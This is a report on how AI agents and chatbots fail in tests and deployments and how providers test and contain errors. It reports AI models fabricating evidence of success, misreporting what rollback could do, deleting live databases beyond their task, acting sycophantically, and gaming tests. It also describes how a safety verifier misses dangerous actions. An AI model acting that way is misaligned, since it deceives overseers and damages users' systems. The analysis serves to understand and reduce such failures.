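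A reader who knows that a run failed also recognises contrary evidence more easily. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening steps of 600 runs, half of them successful, without revealing how they ended. At best, it flagged 29% of the runs that were already past recovery. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before that point. When it wasn't given the task's requirements, it caught only 18% of the runs past recovery, because an agent competently building the wrong thing looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what the user asked for.

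### False reports of success

In Zhao and colleagues' study, only 18% of failed runs ended soon after recovery became impossible. In 24%, the agent mostly tried to fix the wrong problem, and these attempts took up 39% of all the steps wasted after that point.

In 26% of the failed runs, the agent fabricated evidence that it had finished the job. This usually began when the run could no longer succeed, so it hid failures more often than it caused them. If every successful run also reported success, there would be 610 true reports and about 308 fabricated ones, so about a third of the reports would be false. The real share would be higher, since some agents also mistakenly report success when their work is wrong.

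The length of a run doesn't reliably predict failure. Mehtiyev and Assunção, in *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), found that longer runs by coding agents can look more or less likely to fail, depending on whether one adjusts for the agent or for the difficulty of the task. A run can be long because the task is hard or because the agent is checking its work.

### Failures that weren't the agent's

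Human annotators missed the cause of some of the failed runs in Wang and colleagues' collection. In 26 of 58 runs by one system, Microsoft's Magentic-One, a content filter at the model provider rejected a request from the agent in charge and stopped the run. In 25 of these, the experiment's software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The annotators blamed a subordinate agent, usually the one that browsed the web, in 21 of those 25 runs. This result doesn't depend on Claude's annotation, because Wang and colleagues found the crashes with a simple text search.

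Zhao and colleagues planned 5,040 runs but excluded 1,197 of them, almost a quarter, because they ended abnormally or never finished, mainly due to problems with the harness or infrastructure. Excluding them was sensible for a study of how agents behave. But a crash is still a failure to a customer, so the 9% of errors that the study attributes to the environment is too low for estimating how often outside problems stop a tool in use.

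Test runs also leave out the people who use agents. Tang, Chen and colleagues point out in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) that earlier studies looked at agents' behaviour on benchmarks or at what happened to their finished code, but neglected how developers correct an agent while it works. They therefore studied 20,574 real sessions. The runs in Wang and colleagues' sample also took place in sandboxes where an agent couldn't damage anything outside, so their study includes no failures such as deleted customer data or wrongly issued refunds, and the evidence on those comes from deployments.

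### Chatbots that misstate the rules

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in the autumn of 2023. It was meant to be a "one-stop shop", according to *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2024). In March 2024, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it. The chatbot told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips, and it told businesses they could refuse cash, which city law had forbidden since 2020. It also suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers, and it failed to give the correct minimum wage.

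Mayor Eric Adams admitted that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot running and promised "the best chatbot system on the globe". The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city added warnings, improved some answers and seemed to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would answer. In March 2025 the city extended the chatbot to general city services.

City auditors then tested the chatbot again for the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). When they asked how a business should dispose of its trash, it replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. It couldn't help with "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but it could when the auditors changed the last words to "5 year old kid". Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" also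 affected the answers. Researchers rerun and rephrase tasks to find such faults, but the public had already been exposed to these for about two years. The auditors noted that the problems were likely to be worst for people who speak English as a second language.

The city's technology office responded that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate. The auditors objected that the office had used the wrong count of prompts. Based on the number of questions people had actually asked, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. The office had also left out answers it had classed as having room for improvement, and its weekly report for that month recorded no inconsistent answers.

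The two sides disagreed even more about user feedback. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The office said that about 2.25% of responses received negative feedback, which is roughly 50 divided by 2,200. The auditors divided by the 70 ratings and got 71%. Neither number is a failure rate, because the first treats more than 2,100 unrated answers as satisfactory and the second is based on only the 3% of answers that were rated. Dissatisfied people may be more likely to leave a rating.

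The city took the chatbot down in early February 2026, while it was still officially a beta. Its foundations had reportedly cost almost $600,000 to build. The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable", but he was also looking for savings to close a $12 billion budget gap, so its errors weren't the only reason for the shutdown. Nobody has counted how many business owners followed its advice.

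Air Canada's chatbot made a similar error when it gave false information about a discount. A customer complained to a tribunal, which ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in 2024, according to *Lessons from 5 Enterprise AI Failures* (Blake, 2026). Blake takes the ruling to establish that companies are liable for their AI's output, however they build the system. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one small claim.

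### Medical notes in Ontario

The government of Ontario approved a list of vendors whose software doctors could use to write up their conversations with patients. In May 2026, the provincial auditor general reviewed the programme and found that most of the approved systems had recorded a different drug from the one prescribed in test conversations, CP24 (2026) reported. Some had also invented information or made incorrect suggestions about the patient's treatment.

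The bid scoring made such a result likely. Accuracy counted for 4% of the available points and a presence in Ontario for 30%, according to *Ontario civil servants routinely use unapproved AI* (Reevely, 2026). With everything else equal, a local vendor that got no points for accuracy would have beaten a perfectly accurate vendor from elsewhere by 26 points. The same audit, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (Office of the Auditor General of Ontario, 2026), also found that the vendor of a facial recognition system for checking identities had tested it on a sample that was too small and didn't represent the province's population.

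The province replied that the errors had occurred only in testing, as Jeffords (2026) reported for CBC News. If so, the auditor found a problem with how the tools were selected, and there is no evidence that it harmed a patient. The reply is only partly reassuring, because tests are supposed to keep out tools that write down the wrong drug, and these tools still got onto the list. A doctor can correct the drug when reviewing the notes, but someone who reads them a year later probably can't.

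### Agents with access to live systems

On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds with a single call to Railway, the company that hosted them. The disruption lasted more than 30 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems*.

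Railway published its own account, written by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem and decided that deletion was a reasonable step, though nobody had told it to delete anything. It found an access token, which works like a password for software, in a file on the user's computer. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says the company had created the token just to manage web addresses. But the token gave access to everything in the account, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make it obvious which level of access to choose.

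The agent deleted the database through Railway's API, where deletion took effect immediately, whereas a deletion on Railway's website could have been undone for 48 hours. The command also made the ordinary backups appear unavailable. Railway still had separate disaster-recovery copies, and Tom's Hardware reports that it had recovered the data by April 27. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to API deletions and to backups. It also uses its account of the incident to advertise its tools for agents, but it admits enough of its own faults to be credible on the sequence of events.

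Crane, who posts as lifeof_jer, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that two "heavily-marketed vendors" had failed him. When asked, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. This confession got a lot of attention, but it is weak evidence about why the agent acted as it did, because a language model asked to explain an action writes a plausible explanation from the text in its context. The list does suggest that the agent had received rules against such actions and that written rules alone hadn't been enough to stop it.

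Nine months earlier, an agent made by the coding company Replit had deleted data from a user's live database after the user, Jason Lemkin, ordered a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told Lemkin the rollback function couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it anyway. The agent may have invented its answer or lacked information about what the system could do. Either way, a user who believed it would have given up on data that still existed. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced automatic separation of test and live databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode.

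In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division let a coding agent named Kiro change a system that shows customers their costs. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The agent reportedly had an operator's permissions, and no second person had to approve its changes. Amazon disputes that the incident was an AI failure. It introduced mandatory peer review afterwards.

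Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", a misconfigured role that could have caused the same trouble with any tool or with a manual action. It described the event as brief and limited to one service in one of 39 regions, with no inquiries from customers. The two accounts largely agree on what happened but disagree on the cause. Narrower permissions would have prevented the agent from deleting the environment, but an engineer with the same permissions might well not have chosen to delete it. Amazon's diagnosis doesn't show that the agent behaved well, but it is practical, because a company can fix the permissions in an afternoon and can't do much about the model's judgement.

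### Staff cuts that companies reversed

Some companies promised savings assuming AI would take over work, then had to bring people back. In August 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed staff cuts at its call centre within weeks. Blake reports that the Finance Sector Union had produced evidence that calls had increased, although the case for the cuts depended on a decrease. The extra calls could have come from customers the AI had failed to help, or from something unrelated. Either way, the bank had cut staff before it knew whether the work had gone away.

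After a retreat in Hawaii in January 2026, Meta executives considered shrinking some teams by as much as 60% and having AI tools run workflows with minimal human oversight, according to The News International's *Meta's secret plan to cut 60% of some teams with AI* (2026), which draws on internal documents obtained by Reuters. Stan (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* that the company cancelled a second wave of layoffs when its agents didn't perform as well as hoped. The plan also met a rebellion by employees, according to *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026).

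Ford and the payments company Klarna are also rehiring because their AI systems didn't deliver the expected results, according to IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026). Klarna had used a chatbot, while Ford's case concerns quality control and may not involve a language model.

Staffing decisions are poor evidence about reliability. A company may rehire because demand has grown, a union has objected or it cut too many jobs, and it may keep an unreliable tool because the tool is cheap. Scaling back doesn't always mean that a tool has failed, either. *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026) reports that Salesforce, Adobe and two other early adopters now use fewer, more targeted agents and measure their results more strictly. A company could make the same changes because its first agents did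 badly or because it had learned which ones were worth keeping.

### Where the failures happened

The table sorts the failures by place and pairs each company or government case with a similar event from the test runs.

| Place | In deployment | In test runs |
|---|---|---|
| Source material | Ontario's note-taking tools recorded the wrong drug | A managing agent passed on a garbled version of the question |
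| Policy or instructions | Chatbots misstated New York's laws and Air Canada's discount | An agent ignored or forgot a stated requirement |
| Connection to other systems | Railway's interface skipped the 48-hour delay | A content filter stopped the run and the software printed an answer |
| Permissions | Agents could delete live data at PocketOS, Replit and Amazon | An agent renamed its administrator account |
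| Handover to a person | Commonwealth Bank had cut call-centre staff while calls were rising | An agent waited 81 turns for a reply from the wrong colleague |
| False reports | Replit's agent wrongly ruled out a rollback | An agent fabricated evidence of success |

Most of the deployments could go in more than one row. PocketOS lost its database because an agent made a bad decision, a token gave it too much access and an interface had no delay. Changing any one of these would have prevented the loss or made it easy to undo. Press accounts tend to attribute such failures to the agent, while companies more often cite the permissions.

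Outsiders also have trouble determining where a failure started. New York's chatbot may have lacked the law on cash payments, failed to find it or misread it, and any of these faults would have produced the same wrong answer. Wang and colleagues had this problem even with complete records. In 44 of their runs, an agent wrongly approved a result, but the failures had started in five different ways, including bad decisions, invented facts and a garbled handover. A company that tried to fix all 44 by improving the final check would have needed that check to catch all five kinds of fault.

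Still, the deployed agents could damage live systems, and this difference from the test runs is unlikely to be an accident of how the cases were sorted. In the worst of the deployments, the agent's mistake was fairly ordinary. Agents in sandboxes routinely choose a drastic fix or act on an unchecked assumption, and the tester just marks the run as failed. At PocketOS, the agent made the same kind of mistake with access to a live database.

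### Failures nobody publishes

Published cases show that a failure can happen and how it came about, but not how often it happens. Suppose the press reports ten databases deleted by agents in a year. That is one run in a thousand if agents with access to live data completed ten thousand runs that year, but one in a hundred million if they completed a billion. Companies don't publish the number of successful runs, so outsiders can't tell these situations apart.

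The number of failures is uncertain too. Lemkin's and Crane's losses became known because they posted about them. The interruption at Amazon became public because four people told the Financial Times about it. Amazon says no customer had asked about it. There must be other failures that nobody mentioned. But reporters can also blame AI for failures it didn't cause. When the Financial Times later linked AI-written code to several outages of Amazon's shopping site, it had to correct parts of its story. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI tools and that AI didn't cause that one either.

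Case reports also seldom include how well people did the same job. In 2025 Canada's auditor general tested Charlie, the tax agency's chatbot, which picks its answers from prepared scripts rather than generating text. Charlie answered two of six questions correctly, while publicly available AI tools got five right, according to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025). Six questions are too few to rank the tools with much confidence. The agency's human staff gave accurate answers to fewer than one in five of the callers who got through with a question about personal income tax, according to CFJC Today (2025). Those callers didn't ask the same six questions, so the figures don't show that the chatbot was better. But a language model that was wrong a third of the time, which would count as a failure in most accounts of chatbots, might have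 been a large improvement on the phone line.

### Deployments that worked

The Canadian government has had better results with a newer service, AI Answers. It gives short replies drawn only from government websites, with a link to the page where the user should go next. The office that runs it tested it on a few pages before expanding it, and Canada.ca (2025) gives the results of three trials.

| Trial | Web pages offering the service | Questions | Accuracy |
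|---|---|---|---|
| June to July 2025 | 2 | 1,763 | 94% |
| October to November 2025 | 12 | 2,866 | 95% |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | 112 | 3,222 | 96.7% |

The first and third trials each had about 106 wrong answers, but the third had nearly twice as many questions, so the error rate fell by nearly half. That drop is too large to be luck, although the questions may have become easier as the service spread to new pages. Accuracy didn't fall as the service grew from two pages to 112, which is encouraging because a tool that works only on material its makers know well would usually do worse on the new pages.

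These are the government's own figures. New York's technology office also claimed more than 95% before auditors recalculated the figure, and Canada's service has had no comparable outside check. Even at 96.7% accuracy, the Canadian service would give about 33,000 wrong answers per million, so its links to official pages matter. A user with a lot at stake can read the linked page in less time than it would take to find it.

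The cosmetics company L'Oréal gave its tool to employees. To issue a discount code, an adviser used to spend 10 minutes clicking through about 15 screens and now types a request, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). The time advisers spend on a case has fallen by 64%. That figure measures only speed, and the tool could still issue the wrong code. But the adviser knows who asked for the code and what it should be worth, and can see the result before the customer does.

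## How model providers test, release and monitor

Before releasing a new model or update to everyone, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run it on fixed tests, let their own staff use it and try it on a small share of customers. After the full release, they watch for problems and can roll back to the previous version. Both companies have published fairly frank accounts of failures that got past all these checks.

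### Fixed tests and repeated trials

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, such as those in a bug tracker or support queue. It distinguishes capability tests, which contain tasks the agent mostly fails, from regression tests, which contain tasks it should pass nearly every time. A drop in the regression test score means something has broken. Once the agent reliably passes a capability task, the team can move that task to the regression set.

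Regression tests are good at catching old failures that come back but much weaker at catching new ones. If a change breaks 2% of customer requests, a random sample of 50 requests has a 36% chance of including none of the broken ones. Anthropic considers small test sets sufficient early in an agent's development, when each change tends to have a large effect, and says mature agents may need larger and harder sets.

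For agents that deal with customers, Anthropic recommends measuring pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k trials of a task. Each trial has to start from a clean copy of the environment. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version-control history from earlier trials. Several trials can also fail together because the computer running them is short of memory, which makes the agent look consistently bad at a task it could do.

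Anthropic advises testers to check the final state of the environment, because an agent can report that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. Somebody also has to read the records of the runs, because the test itself can be faulty. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing scientific results. A researcher then found vague tasks and a grader that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991. After Anthropic fixed the faults and used a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%.

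### Replaying real conversations

Fixed tests mostly cover failures that people have already thought of. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to look for others. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, removes identifying details and replaces the old model's reply with one from the new model. It then searches the new replies for bad behaviour and counts how often each kind occurs, which gives a forecast of how often it will occur after release. Once the model is released, OpenAI can check the forecast against live traffic.

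OpenAI tested forecasts of how often its models would show 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about the use of tools, on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It made its forecasts for GPT-5.4 Thinking in advance and those for earlier models in retrospect. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

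Forecasts matter most when a new model changes the rate of a behaviour a lot. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares replay with two simpler methods for changes of at least 1.5-fold. Replay's estimate was closer to the true rate than the previous model's rate in 8 of 11 cases, and closer than the estimate from deliberately difficult prompts in 4 of 4. If each comparison were a coin toss, results at least this good would occur 11% and 6% of the time, respectively, so replay is probably better, but there are too few cases to be sure.

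An automated search of the replayed conversations would also have found a new fault in GPT-5.1 before its release. The model sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator but presented this as a web search. Ordinary tests can miss such behaviour if a model acts differently when it recognises a test. GPT-5.2 judged 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones to be tests, but it recognised almost all of the ordinary benchmark tasks as tests.

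Agents are harder to replay because the files and websites they used have since changed, and rerunning their actions on live systems could do damage. OpenAI therefore had a second model imitate the tools, and gave it the original run, the code as it was at the time and a database of earlier tool results. With these, simulated runs passed for real ones 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without them. A rate of 50% would be expected if nobody could tell the two apart. OpenAI used 120,000 of its employees' sessions with GPT-5.4 to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave as a coding agent inside the company.

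OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's volume, a fault exactly at that limit would occur at least 12,500 times a day. The method also regenerates only one reply per conversation, so it can miss problems that build up over several turns. The 20 behaviours are kinds of misconduct, so the study doesn't measure how often a model gives an honest wrong answer, though OpenAI says the method could measure any property of a model's behaviour.

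### Staff use, limited release and monitoring

People who use a new model every day can notice problems that nobody has written a test for. OpenAI has its experts try new models in sessions it calls "vibe checks". But staff aren't typical customers, and they may be using a different version of the product.

An A/B test on a small share of real users can reveal problems with requests that staff never thought to make. The test can take days or weeks to give a clear result, and it only detects problems that affect what the provider measures, such as users' ratings and habits. A gradual release limits the damage from a fault but also produces fewer examples of it. If one request in 10,000 goes wrong, a provider that sends 20,000 requests to the new version will see about two failures, and probably won't recognise them as a pattern.

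Monitoring after release covers the whole range of real use, but it finds failures only after users have encountered them. Live requests also have no correct answers to compare outputs against. Anthropic warns that user feedback is sparse, leans towards severe problems and rarely explains what went wrong. A rollback stops further harm from the new version but can't undo what an agent has already deleted or sent.

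### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning its responses were aimed too much at pleasing users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's review process didn't catch this.

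The update had generally done well on the fixed tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update with good results. It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

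None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems. The A/B test couldn't make up for this, because people often like being agreed with. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and the A/B test relied partly on the same kind of ratings, so it partly measured the approval that OpenAI had trained the model to win. The company also thinks that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem.

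By Sunday, April 27, two days after the release was complete, OpenAI could see that there was a problem with the model's behavior. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The response was quick, but even a brief fault could affect many people, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

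OpenAI then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality problems, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good. Until then it had used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to stop releases. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce small updates along with their known limitations.

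### Anthropic's server faults of August 2025

A model's answers can also get worse without anyone changing the model. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers were getting worse, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three faults in the systems that ran the models.

The first was a routing error. Anthropic had set up servers for an upcoming version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens at once. From August 5, some ordinary requests went to these servers by mistake and got worse answers. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

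The other two faults came from updates in late August to servers that use Google's TPU chips. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The other affected the fast, approximate method Anthropic was using to find the most probable next tokens. Under certain conditions, a fault in the compiler (the program that translates code for the chip) made this method return completely wrong tokens. An older workaround had hidden the fault, but Anthropic removed the workaround after engineers fixed what they believed was the underlying problem. Anthropic published the share of affected requests only for the routing error.

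Anthropic's tests didn't show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and partly because the results were too noisy. Suppose a model passes 80% of a 500-task benchmark, and a fault ruins 0.8% of its runs. The score would fall by about 0.6 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of 1.8 points. If the fault ruined 16% of runs, the score would fall by 13 points. That would be obvious, but only to someone testing the live servers during the hour when the fault was that common. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on its production systems. It also switched to an exact method for picking tokens and added a check for unexpected characters.

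The complaints were confusing because users had very different experiences. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A small error rate can affect that many people. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, a user would need to send only about 45 messages to have a 30% chance of it happening at least once. In practice, once a conversation had reached the wrong server, later messages tended to go there too, so some users were affected repeatedly while others noticed nothing. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read to investigate.

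The risk of a misrouted request also depended heavily on which company's cloud service a customer used. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic on Amazon's service but stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Anthropic had similar trouble the following year. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes a month of complaints to three changes in the company's coding agent and related products. The models and servers were working normally this time, and customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) weren't affected.

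On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning to make it faster. Its tests had detected a slight loss of quality, but Anthropic misjudged whether users would accept it. It reversed the change on April 7.

The second change, on March 26, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it acted as it did. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the software kept clearing it on every later turn. Claude carried on working but became forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and use by staff. It appeared only in sessions left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, and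 now wants more of its staff to use exactly the version that customers get.

The third change was an instruction, added on April 16, to keep replies short. Anthropic had tested it internally for several weeks and found no harm. When Anthropic later removed the instructions one line at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop in performance. Drops of this size take many runs to detect. For an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 70% to 67% at the usual significance level, a tester needs nearly 3,800 independent runs of each version, though running both versions on the same tasks can reduce the number. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after adding it. It now runs a broad set of tests for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's standing instructions, and it plans longer trial periods and gradual releases for changes that might lower quality.

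### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. The model would have appeared in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain said it showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

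This was a serious fault in a model meant to need less supervision. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that the model was expected to improve on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had also gone beyond its task by using an access token it happened to find. A test that only checks whether the job got done can reward this behaviour, because an agent that takes extra access will sometimes finish a job that a more careful agent would stop and ask about. OpenAI needed separate tests that counted overreach as a failure.

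The decision also suggests that OpenAI's commitment after the sycophancy episode had some effect. In early 2025, deception tests were mostly used to track progress, but in 2026 deception helped stop a major release a few weeks before its planned date. Still, one shelved model doesn't show how strict OpenAI's release standard is. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how often GPT-6.1 Astra deceived or overstepped, and how often OpenAI's released models do so on the same tests. The delay was also short, since Hong was testing the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November.

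### What system cards tell a buyer

Providers publish a system card or safety report with a major new model, mainly about its dangers. Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon has long chapters on weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. The part closest to everyday reliability is an assessment of "specification gaming, cheating and overreach", which covers the sort of behaviour that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

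As of June 2026, the rates of bad behaviour in OpenAI's system cards came from the set of difficult prompts that the replay study used for comparison. A model that fails on 2% of those prompts might fail on a far smaller share of ordinary requests. The figures are therefore useful for comparing how two models handle difficult prompts, but not for predicting how many failures a customer will see.

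Neither kind of result shows how often a model succeeds when it repeats the same task. Buyers mostly have to get that figure from outsiders such as Rabanser and colleagues, and the newest models they tested date from May 2026, which makes them older than the ones now on sale. Providers could easily publish more. A provider that runs each benchmark task ten times to get a steadier average already has the data to calculate pass^10 and the share of tasks on which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

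### Version pinning and what customers can check

A company that builds a product on a provider's model can often pin the version, meaning its software requests a particular dated release instead of whatever the provider currently offers under the model's general name. People who use a chatbot usually can't do this. In GPT-4o's first year, OpenAI made five major updates to the model in ChatGPT, all under the same name.

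Pinning a model version keeps the model the same but not the servers or the product around it, so it would have helped with only some of these failures.

| Failure | Would pinning the model have helped? |
|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o, 2025 | Yes, for software that could request an earlier dated version |
| Anthropic's server faults, 2025 | No, because the same model was running on faulty systems |
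| Less reasoning by default in Claude Code, 2026 | No, but users could raise the setting themselves |
| Lost reasoning and short replies in Claude Code, 2026 | No, because the faults were in the product around the model |

Pinning is also temporary, because providers retire old versions. The customer then has to move to a newer model, which can break a working system, as some of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed found. Anthropic says teams with good tests can upgrade in days, while teams without them face weeks of checking.

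Customers can check a new model by replaying their own saved requests on it while the old one is still available. They can also run a fixed set of requests every day to watch for a decline. A test of a few hundred requests wouldn't have revealed Anthropic's routing error when it affected 0.8% of requests, but would have revealed it at 16% if the test had run at the right time.

Customers can't check the provider's figures this way because, as OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog, outside evaluators generally can't see real conversations, which are private. OpenAI tested a substitute by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. An outsider could therefore notice if a provider's claimed rate is wrong by a factor of ten, but not if it is wrong by a factor of two.

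## How products are designed to contain errors

A company that builds a product on someone else's model has little control over how often the model errs, but it can decide which tasks the product accepts, what a wrong output can affect, and who or what checks the output first. The simplest measure is to narrow the task. An insurance agent that follows the same steps for every claim has fewer ways to go wrong than one that chooses its own steps, and testers can check more of its possible behavior. But a fixed workflow fails on requests its designers didn't foresee, and the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed knowingly gave up capability for control.

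Software can also force the output into a set format by ruling out every token that would break it. A date field then always contains a date, so the program that reads it won't crash, though the date can still be wrong.

Some tools, including Canada's AI Answers, retrieve passages from approved sources and answer only from those, so they depend less on what the model learned in training. The model can still misread a passage, and the tool has to decline questions that the sources don't cover. AI Answers' reported accuracy of 96.7% is encouraging, but it doesn't separate the effect of the approved sources from that of the model or the choice of questions.

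### Permissions and sandboxes

Limited permissions reduce the damage from mistakes, though not their frequency. The agent at PocketOS couldn't have deleted a database if its token had only allowed it to manage web addresses. Someone has to work out what access each task needs, and an agent is a poor choice for that job. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal session in which Claude had to set up read-only access to billing data but tried to assign a role with full control of the account.

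A sandbox isolates the agent from the rest of the computer and the network. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Sandboxes therefore suit writing and testing code much better than customer service, where isolating an agent from the payment system would block correct refunds as well as wrong ones.

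### The arithmetic of checking

When an agent does need access to live systems, a verifier can check its output before it takes effect. The verifier can be a test, a rule, a second model or a person. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time, and an automatic verifier catches 80% of its errors but wrongly rejects 5% of its good outputs. Rejected outputs go to a person. For 1,000 outputs, this gives the following numbers:

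| | Pass | Go to a person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Wrong | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and a check flags 80 of the errors along with 45 correct outputs. The 875 outputs that pass contain 20 errors, so the error rate falls from 10% to 2.3%. A person reviews the 125 flagged outputs, more than a third of which are correct. If that person misses half of the 80 flagged errors, 60 errors get through in total instead of 20.

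Whether people should check every output depends on how much time an uncaught error would waste. Suppose a task takes ten minutes by hand and checking an output takes three. Reviewing every output takes an average of four minutes per task, including redoing the failures. Reviewing only the rejected outputs takes an average of 1.2 minutes per task but lets through 20 errors per thousand. Even if reviewers never miss an error, checking every output saves time overall only if each uncaught error would waste more than about two hours and 20 minutes.

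Handing over the cases in which the agent reports low confidence is a cheaper way to choose cases for review, but it worked no better than random selection for most of the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested on τ-bench.

Anthropic has published error rates for the verifier in Claude Code's auto mode, a second model that checks potentially harmful actions before they run. A fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the first one blocks, which cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The 17% is based on only 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the verifier correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user said as permission.

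At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 200 checked actions has a 55% chance of at least one false block. Claude Code therefore returns the reason for the block to the agent, which usually finds another way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands over to the user. The verifier never receives the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one might get a bad action approved.

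### Voting

Without a verifier, a team can run the agent several times and take the majority answer. With three independent runs at 90%, the majority is right with probability

$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972,$$

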